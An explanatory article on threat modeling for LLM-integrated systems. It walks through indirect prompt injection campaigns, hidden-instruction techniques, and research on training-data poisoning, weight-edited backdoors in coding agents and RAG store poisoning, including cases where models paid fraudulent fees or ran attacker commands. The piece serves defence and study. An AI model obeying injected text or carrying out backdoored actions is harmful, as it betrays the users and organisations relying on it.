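# How threat models for LLM-integrated systems fall behind new attacks, and how to keep them current

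## What does a threat model for prompt injection assume, and how does it go out of date?

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, through which routes, and to what effect. Software teams usually write one while they are designing a product, when the design is still easy to change, and keep it as a record of what they chose to defend and against whom. Since late 2022, many teams have had to write threat models for LLM-integrated systems, in which a large language model (LLM) reads inputs, produces outputs or operates other programs. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many of these threat models centre on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in front of the model and the model follows it as an instruction. Attackers can also plant data that a model learns from in training, plant documents that it looks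 up when it answers, or put instructions inside an image or a recording. A threat model centred on injected text can describe that attack accurately and still omit all of these.

A company might run an assistant for its staff that answers questions from shared documents, reads the attachments on incoming e-mail, keeps a memory of earlier conversations, and can send e-mail on an employee's behalf. An attacker can exploit each of these functions.

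### How a team builds a threat model

Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) divides threat modeling into four steps: diagramming the system, listing the threats, choosing mitigations, and verifying the result. Teams also list their assets, the things worth protecting. For the company assistant, these include the documents, the employees' mailboxes, the accuracy of the answers, and the company's reputation with the people who receive its e-mail. Microsoft's guide for developers, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, also lists machine-learning models and their training data as assets, which a team that rents its model from a supplier can easily overlook.

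The drawing is a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In the company assistant's diagram, staff and outside e-mail senders are external entities. The assistant's own program, the language model and the e-mail tool are processes, and the document store and the memory are data stores. One flow carries an employee's question to the program. Another carries passages from the document store into the model's input before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Other flows bring attachments in and take finished e-mail out.

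Across this picture the team draws trust boundaries, which are lines where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. A typical boundary separates the public internet from a private network. The team may need to check data that crosses a boundary, or may block it, so where the team draws the line determines what gets examined. If the line is between the company and the internet, an attachment from outside crosses it, but a document in the shared store does not.

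Many teams look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six categories whose initials form the name. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each category with the security property it violates. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, and violates authentication. Tampering is unauthorised change to data or code, and violates integrity. Repudiation means denying an action, which is possible where the system keeps no reliable record. Information disclosure breaks confidentiality, denial of service breaks availability, and elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains powers the system never granted, breaks authorisation. The team checks whether any of the six could happen at each element of the diagram. Microsoft's trainers had earlier asked people to brainstorm, but found that some structure worked much better. According to the company's guide, STRIDE helps beginners but can miss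 design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker.

According to the same guide, a well-written threat identifies the attacker, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. An entry for the company assistant might describe an outside sender who knows an employee's address and e-mails them a file that contains instructions. The assistant reads the file while summarising the inbox, and e-mails confidential documents to the sender. The team lists its defences alongside the entry, such as stripping hidden text from attachments or asking the employee to approve each outgoing message, and then tests whether they work.

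No team can examine everything, so a threat model also contains assumptions that mark where the analysis stops. Microsoft's guide gives common examples: open-source components contain no malicious code, cloud services are trustworthy, and every logged-in user means well. Each such assumption removes a whole group of threats from the list, and nobody then has a reason to look for them. The guide therefore tells teams to challenge their assumptions and work out what happens if they are false. Challenging assumptions matters even more for AI. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that threat modelling developed for software with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs, and that generative systems break many of those expectations.

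### Why a language model obeys what it reads

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, usually to get round the model's restrictions or make it reveal the developer's instructions. The attacker therefore needs access to the system.

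Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker needs no such access. They introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts hostile text in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an e-mail, imported code or a documentation file. They demonstrated it against code-completion tools, test applications of their own, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The possible effects they listed include data theft, fraud, false summaries and loss of service. They also described a worm that spreads through models that can both read and send e-mail, as the company assistant can. An injected message makes the model send copies of that message to other people.

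Such systems are vulnerable because of how they assemble their input. When an employee asks about travel expenses, the assistant's program joins the developer's instructions, the question and the fetched passages into one prompt. The model receives this prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the most likely next token. The developer can label some of the text as instructions and some as a document, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat them differently.

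David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's data so the database never executes that data. Language models have no such separation. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise their instructions or by wrapping outside text in tags, but David C thinks it quite possible that no measure will ever stop prompt injection completely. He advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct control of each tool the model can call. In the case of the company assistant, the attacker could send e-mail as an employee.

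### A threat model from June 2023

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications* is an early public example of how a competent analyst modeled these threats. GTKlondike wrote it in June 2023 for the AI Village, a community that works on AI security. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, had just started its list for LLM applications, which now ranks prompt injection first.

GTKlondike's diagram shows outside sources of prompts, the model, server-side functions that the model can call, and private data sources. A trust boundary separates the model from each of the other three. The boundary with the outside sources applies in both directions, because a user or a web page can steer the model's output, and that output can then harm another user or program. GTKlondike applied STRIDE at each boundary and found seven vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, unfiltered model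 output that leads to code execution, and unrestricted access to private data. The main recommendations were to treat all model output as untrusted and to place access controls outside the model. These recommendations have held up, and David C gave similar advice two and a half years later.

Training data is the most explicit omission. GTKlondike assumed that the model "is complete already" and left data poisoning, the planting or altering of training data, off the list. GTKlondike argued that poisoning requires either an attacker with a developer's access to the data or developers who accept data straight from untrusted sources, and that the list should include only threats with a recent documented case outside academic research. Two details in the same document fit poorly with this reasoning. GTKlondike illustrated the second route with a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though not a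 recent one. The hypothetical application also stores its conversations to improve future models, so anyone who talks to it can contribute to its training data. GTKlondike discussed those stored conversations as a privacy issue.

The omission is harder to see with retrieval, because the diagram does include internal documents and vector databases (stores that find passages by similarity of meaning). The threats listed at that boundary are that outsiders control the model's output and that users reach information they should not see. None of the seven vulnerabilities describes an attacker who plants a document in the store for the model to fetch. One stated assumption is that prompts from server-side functions come only from internal channels, while web look-ups and e-mail count as external. The analysis therefore covered hostile text on a web page, but not the same text once somebody had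 saved it to an internal store.

The threat model does not mention images or audio. Its examples of outside sources are users, website content and the bodies of e-mails, and its vulnerabilities do not include memory that carries an attack from one conversation to the next.

GTKlondike presented the threat model as a high-level starting point and warned that it was not exhaustive, so it would be unfair to fault it for being short. Unlike many threat models, it also writes down its assumptions, so a later reader can see which ones to reconsider. But its gaps can't be explained by ignorance of the attacks, because four months earlier Greshake and colleagues had already mentioned poisoned files in a retrieval system, injections that persist because the model copies them into its memory, and prompts hidden in images. In the case of training data, at least, GTKlondike left the threat off the list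 because it seemed unlikely, and judgements about likelihood go out of date.

Eight months later, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, set out a broader threat model. It includes poisoned training data and what it calls "persistent worlds", in which one person's content reaches the model while it is working for somebody else, such as when a model summarises a forum thread to which the attacker has posted. It also recommends treating the language model itself as a potential attacker when deciding what it may access.

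### Text injection in real use

Text injection remains a current and unsolved problem. In 2026 the security company Zscaler, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, described two campaigns it had found on live websites.

One site posed as documentation for a Python software library. Its operators filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking and hid instructions in it for AI agents (models that browse and act with little supervision). Some of the instructions were in text positioned far off the screen, and others were in structured metadata meant for search engines, which an agent may give more weight than ordinary page text. They described paying three dollars for a licence key as a routine step in fixing a programming error. Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox on 26 models. The agent paid when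 running on four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the sums small to stay within the spending limits people set for their agents.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat it as the authoritative address. When the test supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, no model accepted the imitation. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation in one set-up and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

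These results show that criminals have deployed the technique and that some models comply, but not that anyone has lost money through an agent. The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the wallet may have been used in earlier attacks.

The case closest to the company assistant is a phishing campaign in which each e-mail targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an analysis of the campaign that the security firm Barracuda published in October 2026. The e-mail carried a password-protected attachment, which ordinary scanners have trouble opening, and gave the reader the password. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. It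 resembled internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a sender by reputation. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The company gave no figure for how common the campaign was.

A much larger survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches partly by hand. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,300. Many were not attacks on users. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about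 3,000 to detect AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Fifty-four templates accounted for the wording of 95% of cases.

The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages that contained such text, in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These rates are not directly comparable with Zscaler's four models out of 26, because they are shares of trials rather than of models, and the tasks differed. Both studies also miss many injections, because a search for known phrases finds only those that a phrase filter would catch, and a careful attacker avoids those phrases.

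For the company assistant, then, prompt injection by text stays on the list. Attacks through training data, document stores and images add to it.

### Four assumptions behind the company assistant

Suppose the company's security team wrote its threat model with text injection in mind. It covers hostile employees who type instructions and outsiders who send instructions by e-mail, and it is based on four assumptions.

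1. The model is sound as supplied. The company did not train the model and has never seen the training data, so its diagram starts from a finished product, as GTKlondike's did.
2. Documents in the company store can be trusted. Only people with a staff login can add a document, so the team drew the trust boundary around the store, and passages go from there into the model's input without inspection.
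3. Nothing harmful carries over between sessions. The team analysed one conversation at a time and thought of the memory as a list of employees' preferences.
4. Hostile instructions arrive as text that a filter can inspect. A scanning program checks e-mails and attachments for suspicious wording before the model reads them.

All four resemble assumptions teams make about conventional software. Trusting a supplied model is much like trusting an open-source component, and trusting the document store amounts to trusting everyone who can log in.

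Text alone already challenges the fourth assumption. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Barracuda found attackers hiding instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, zero-width characters, and Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. A filter can strip or decode each of these only if its developers anticipated it.

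The assumptions also depend on one another, so the team may analyse each entry point correctly and still miss an attack path that runs through several of them. If an attachment passes the filter and an employee saves it to the shared store, the assistant will treat it as a trusted document, and may then copy its contents into memory, which is also trusted. Zscaler raises a similar concern that when an agent mistakes a malicious site for a genuine one, the site's content may enter a RAG system.

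### Three ways of going out of date

A threat model most plainly goes out of date when the system gains an input or a data source. Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing Chat sidebar that, if the user enabled it, let the model read whatever page was open. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page, invisible to the user, then affected the model. A threat model that covered only the chat window could have been complete before the user enabled this feature and incomplete afterwards, even if attackers had learned nothing new. Adding tools or memory has the same effect, and Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* lists both among the reasons to treat threat modelling for AI as continuing work rather than a one-time checklist. The company assistant would change in this way once it began to read attachments.

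A threat model can also go out of date when the system doesn't change, because a known attack becomes cheap enough for attackers to use. Indirect injection through web pages has been public knowledge since February 2023, and for some time a team could reasonably have marked it as possible but unlikely. In April 2026 Google reported the results of a search for injections in several snapshots of Common Crawl. It separated malicious injections from pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away, and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections were crude, and Google saw no large-scale use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. But it expects more and better attacks, because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which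 lowers their costs.

The part about costs is a forecast, and a rise between two dates is weak evidence of a trend. But Zscaler's first campaign fits the forecast. The same operator had ten code repositories, each linked to a similar fake site, and once the hidden text is written, copying it to another site takes almost no effort, so the attacker can accept a low success rate. A team reviewing its threat model on this evidence would keep its description of the attack and raise its estimate of the attack's likelihood.

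Sometimes a new attack class appears, meaning a family of attacks whose entry point and mechanism are missing from the threat model. Indirect prompt injection was one in early 2023. Until then, as Greshake and colleagues observed, people had assumed that the hostile text came from the user. A threat model from December 2022 might have listed every kind of malicious user and every trick they could type. After February 2023, it also needed to include anyone who could write a web page, e-mail or file that the model might read, which meant adding external entities to the diagram and flows from them.

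An attack that is new to a threat model is often already known to researchers. Data poisoning, for example, is older than prompt injection. Tay, which nccdavid cites as a successful case, learned to produce offensive output from messages that hostile users sent it in 2016, six years before anyone used the term prompt injection. When Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, they compared it with existing research on backdoors in language models, which are hidden behaviours learned in training that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. So when the company's team adds poisoned training data to its threat model in 2026, the attack is new to the document but not to the field. A team that looks for gaps only in the latest research will miss those hidden by its old assumptions.

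## How does poisoned training data break the assumption that the model is sound?

The threat model for the company assistant assumes that the language model is sound as supplied. A supplier builds such a model in stages, and at each stage other people may contribute data or handle the model itself. An attacker among them can poison the data, often to plant a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears. This may happen before the company buys access to the model, and the input that triggers the backdoor may contain no instruction for a filter to find.

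### Who can reach the training data

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most data, mostly text from the public web. Anyone who can publish or edit a public web page can try to get text into that data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

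The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. A stranger on the web can't normally add to this set, but developers often buy it from outside contractors, and an attacker could be one of them. An attacker could also poison the data when a customer fine-tunes a model on its own records, as GTKlondike's hypothetical application would have done with its stored conversations.

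Preference training teaches the model which of two answers people prefer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the model directly on pairs of answers labelled by preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to score well with it, commonly using the PPO algorithm. Whoever labels the pairs or supplies the dataset can poison either method. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, which leaves outsiders less to tamper with.

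Training produces a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Anyone can download the checkpoint of an open-weight model, retrain or edit it, and publish the altered version on a public hub such as Hugging Face. Developers who keep their weights private have to worry about insiders and about intruders who get in through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Access to the checkpoint gives an attacker control of the whole model, rather than just the small fraction of the data that an attacker can poison in pretraining.

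### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of examples to make the correct continuation more likely. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd string, always followed by the same kind of text. The model predicts those documents better if it learns to produce that text after the string. The string appears nowhere else in the data, so the new rule doesn't worsen the model's other predictions, and no clean example corrects it.

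*Kerkoporta*, a 2026 study by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues from Northeastern University and Microsoft, writes the attacker's goal as two conditions. Here f₀ is the original model, f is the poisoned model, x is an ordinary input, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added.

- On clean input, f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so the model stays as useful as before.
- On triggered input, f(τ(x)) equals the output that the attacker chose.

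The researchers targeted coding agents, which read and edit a software project and run commands in it. A carelessly trained model might learn to misbehave after any tool output, even without the trigger. So the researchers paired each poisoned example with a clean copy of the same task, in which there was no trigger and the agent carried on working. Only the trigger distinguished the two copies, so the model had to rely on it. In eleven of twelve test conditions, the poisoned models never misbehaved when the trigger was absent.

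A team that tests a model on ordinary tasks is checking the first condition, which the attacker has made sure the model meets. After some further training, the smaller of the two poisoned models scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark and 40.9% on another, compared with 31.0% and 42.9% for the original model. A customer comparing these scores would have no reason to reject the poisoned model.

Testers can see a backdoor only if their test includes its trigger, which may not look like one. AISLE's company blog post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models trained to repair security flaws correctly in any project, but to add one extra line, harmless in this demonstration, whenever the code came from the Linux kernel. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so testers had no secret word to search for. Syros and colleagues also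 made a backdoor depend on the agent's set-up. When the agent had a particular tool, the backdoor fired in 62.8% of triggered trials on one model and 95.0% on the other. When they removed the tool, it never fired. Anyone who tested those models in a simplified set-up without that tool would have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Pretraining datasets can seem safe from poisoning because they are large enough to dilute a small amount of poisoned data. Earlier experiments seemed to support this view because researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the number of documents the attacker must plant grows with the dataset.

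Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights) and trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, generally more for larger models. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each document began like an ordinary text, then had the trigger followed by several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

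The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in all the models by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

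At the 0.1% rate of the earlier experiments, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here, to poison the largest model. If 250 documents are enough, a bigger dataset does not protect the model. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web takes in more pages that strangers can edit. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

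They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

However, a model can easily be taught to produce gibberish, and this is of limited use to an attacker beyond disrupting a service. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into a product. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

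### Whether clean training afterwards removes it

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through pretraining and post-training. They pretrained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on only clean data to become an agent that writes command-line commands, using fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could mark.

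The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script, so one memorised command lets them choose later what to do on the victim's machine.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such an ordinary path could appear in a request from the victim's own staff, so the attacker would not have to send anything.

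They also compared two kinds of poison. With documents that imitated a chat in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% success with the ordinary string. With documents that stated the connection as a fact, in the style of a manual or a note about a software change, it reached 92.7%. Hu and colleagues think that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding but leaves a belief intact. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because it reads like normal technical prose.

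The results after post-training, for documents that stated the connection as a fact, were as follows.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 samples | Single samples that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
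| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of test prompts for which the command appeared at least once in 32 runs, so the rate per run could be much lower. If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of producing the command, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)³². Setting this equal to 0.927 gives p = 1 − 0.073^(1/32), or about 8%. This is the minimum average across prompts. The average must be higher if some prompts are more susceptible than others, because further hits on the same prompt don't raise the count.

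The measured single-sample rate was 50.9%, far above the minimum. If the backdoor had been equally likely to fire on every prompt, fewer than one prompt in a billion would have gone through all 32 samples without triggering it, yet about 7% did. The backdoor must therefore have fired almost every time on some prompts and hardly ever on others. The single-sample rate is the relevant one for an employee making one request. An attacker who can wait while hundreds of employees use the system cares more about the share of prompts that triggered the backdoor at least once in 32 samples.

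Two features of the experiment limit what the table shows. Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The two triggers also came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap between them. Prompts with the ordinary string were requests for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step, while those with the rare string were unrelated chores from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install.

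The poisoning did create a backdoor, though. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the attacker's command on any prompt. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on the chores without a trigger, and their average score on general benchmarks stayed within one point of the clean models' at every model size.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish. In five runs covering all three model sizes, the models never produced the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced it on 1.4% of rare-string prompts in 32 tries, and the main experiments used about 500,000 documents. So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. The number needed seems to depend on how complicated the behaviour is and how much training follows. It is unclear whether that number still stays constant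 as models grow, because 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% on the three sizes, with a single run each.

### Why another study found that clean training worked

Five months earlier, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained an everyday trigger sentence. Poisoning 2% of the examples in which the model should refuse, about 90 examples, gave the backdoor a success rate of over 90%. After clean preference training with either DPO or PPO, the rate fell to nearly zero on all four models.

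The researchers describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than removed, because poison in preference training could bring it back. Their best evidence comes from PPO, where poisoning 5% of the preference pairs did almost nothing by itself but revived the backdoor in the larger models if the fine-tuning data had also been poisoned. The evidence from DPO is weaker, since poisoned preference pairs could produce a strong backdoor even without poisoned fine-tuning data.

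Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the command in 48.7% of single samples before DPO and 48.3% after, so differences in counting rules don't explain the disagreement. The stage at which the poison entered might matter, and so might the amount, since half a million varied documents may have a more lasting effect than 90 examples.

A more likely explanation is what the preference data trained the model to do. Both teams used a public dataset in which people prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. Sanderson and colleagues had planted a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers, so this data trained the model directly against it. Hu and colleagues had planted one that made the model install something from a particular address, which had little to do with the data. Clean training may weaken a backdoor only when it happens to train the opposite behaviour.

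Syros and colleagues provide some support for this. Their backdoor was also planted through fine-tuning and also made the agent run a harmful command. After clean reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the attack success rate for the smaller model went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The reward depended on completing the task, which the agent could do while also running the attacker's command, so the training didn't penalise the command. Nobody has yet settled the matter by planting the same behaviour in two models, one at each stage, and giving both the same clean training.

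### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Microsoft published several pieces of work on this threat in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* measures what an attacker can do by fine-tuning an open model and publishing it with an appealing description.

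The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware, on about 2,400 clean coding tasks plus poisoned examples. Depending on the version, the planted command deleted the project, leaked everything the user typed at the command line, or gave the attacker remote access. They tested the models on five public code repositories not used in training. When there were at most 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the attack they tried never worked on these repositories. At 25% it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50% in 84% to 95%. Someone who slips a few examples into another company's dataset would be unlikely to reach these proportions, but someone who publishes their own version of a model can add as many poisoned examples as they like.

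The backdoor also worked, though less well, in agent software that the researchers had not used to train it. It depended on the model's written reasoning, which mentioned the trigger before the model acted. Without that step, the success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. A defender who reads the reasoning might therefore catch this version, but Syros and colleagues point to other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks entirely harmless.

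The attack needs little hardware. The fine-tuning in *Kerkoporta* ran on a single data-centre GPU, and the reinforcement learning that restored the model's skills needed four.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses almost no poisoned data. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that each contribute to its next prediction, and some of them do almost nothing on normal text. The researchers rewrote a handful of these dormant neurons to respond to a trigger and push the model to write out the attacker's command token by token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, changing seven neurons made the command appear in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the clean ones. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the command appeared in 51.0% or 83.7% of triggered tests, depending on how many examples the researchers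 used to tune the edit. An AI agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026.

An attacker can backdoor a model by editing its finished weights, without poisoning any training data. A supplier could therefore vet every document it trains on and still deliver a backdoored model, so a threat model should list weight tampering separately from data poisoning.

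### Finding a backdoor in the weights

If the weights are available, a defender can look for the backdoor without guessing the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner for open-weight models, which TechForge (2026) reports works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the intended behaviour. It looks for leaks from the model's memory and for telltale patterns in how the model distributes its attention over the input. Such a tool is useful because, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), poisoned models behave normally in almost all conditions, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic.

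Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for edited neurons. Without a clean copy for comparison, it flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints in their tests and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the untouched ones. Its usefulness depends on how common tampering is. If one in a thousand checkpoints on a public hub were tampered with, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each tampered checkpoint it caught. It could help someone decide which models to examine more closely, but a hub could not rely on it to block uploads.

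Comparing the model with its original weights is more reliable, because this kind of edit changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. The comparison doesn't help if the original was poisoned in pretraining. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft as saying that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt, and that a customer therefore needs to know where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

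### How likely such an attack is

All of this evidence is experimental, and most of it comes from small models. The pretraining studies tested models of up to 13 billion parameters for gibberish and 4 billion for commands, while the most capable commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success rose with model size in their tests, but they are extrapolating from three sizes. Their study also left out the phase of training on selected high-quality data that many developers add after pretraining.

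The researchers also placed the poison in the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters without knowing when or how the developer collects data. Hu and colleagues cite later work showing that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, but their own attack would still need several hundred thousand documents to reach the success rates in the table.

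There is little evidence that attackers have used these methods. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using the neuron-editing technique. In 2023, as a demonstration, the company Mithril Security uploaded a model to Hugging Face that it had edited to state one particular falsehood. The model still did well on standard benchmarks. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a dormant backdoor shows no signs until it is triggered.

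A company that rents a model from a large supplier should therefore include poisoned pretraining in its threat model as a risk with serious consequences and a low but very uncertain likelihood. A team that downloads a modified checkpoint from an unknown publisher should rate the likelihood higher, because an attacker who publishes a checkpoint needs little hardware and no access to anyone else's systems.

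### What a customer can check

A company that only sends requests to a supplier's model cannot scan the weights or compare them with an original, but it can ask the supplier about them. Zeng and colleagues advise customers to ask which base model the supplier started from, what it changed, and what audits it has done. The company could also ask who supplied the fine-tuning and preference data, and who inside the supplier can alter the weights before release.

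*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, says that model cards, signatures, hashes and inventories of components improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. For example, a valid signature on a poisoned model confirms only that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it.

The company can also run its own tests. Since the experiments used ordinary strings and tool-dependent triggers, these tests should use the assistant's real tools and settings, and include names, file paths and phrases that its staff use daily. The tests may reveal a backdoor, but passing them is little evidence that there is none, because they can cover only a tiny fraction of possible triggers. Logs of the assistant's actions, as opposed to its written output, give the company another chance to notice a backdoor once it is triggered.

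The team must take the rest on trust: that the supplier's filters caught any poison in the pretraining data, that nobody tampered with the weights, and that the model answering its requests is the one the supplier audited. The team can record these assumptions in place of the old one and add an entry for what happens if any of them is wrong. For example, the entry might describe somebody altering the model before delivery so that an everyday phrase in a customer's e-mail makes the assistant send confidential documents to an outside address. The filter on incoming mail would pass that e-mail because it contains no instruction. An employee who had to approve each outgoing message might still stop the assistant from sending the documents.

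## How does poisoning a document store or an assistant's memory differ from prompt injection?

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights may still change what the model looks up. The company's threat model treats both of the assistant's sources, the shared document store and the memory, as trusted. Text injected through an e-mail usually affects the model's output once, when the model reads that e-mail. A planted document or memory can affect the output each time the system fetches it, which may be weeks later and for a different employee. The planted text may also be just a false statement, with no instruction in it.

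### How a passage reaches the model

A RAG system prepares its store before anyone asks a question. A program splits each document into passages, often of around 100 words. An encoder (a small neural network) then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks something, the system turns the question into a vector as well and scores every passage by its similarity to the question:

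S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a passage, f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is a measure of similarity such as the dot product. The system puts the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the model's input along with the question. The score depends only on the text of the question and the passage, not on who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

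Suppose an employee asks which bank account the company uses to pay Halden Freight, a haulage firm, and the system fetches five passages. The ranking might look like this, with invented scores.

| Passage | Score | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note about Halden Freight's account | 0.90 | absent | 1 |
| Supplier list, Halden Freight entry | 0.86 | 1 | 2 |
| Halden Freight contract, payment terms | 0.82 | 2 | 3 |
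| Guide to paying suppliers | 0.74 | 3 | 4 |
| Minutes of a meeting with Halden Freight | 0.71 | 4 | 5 |
| Halden Freight invoice from March | 0.68 | 5 | not fetched |
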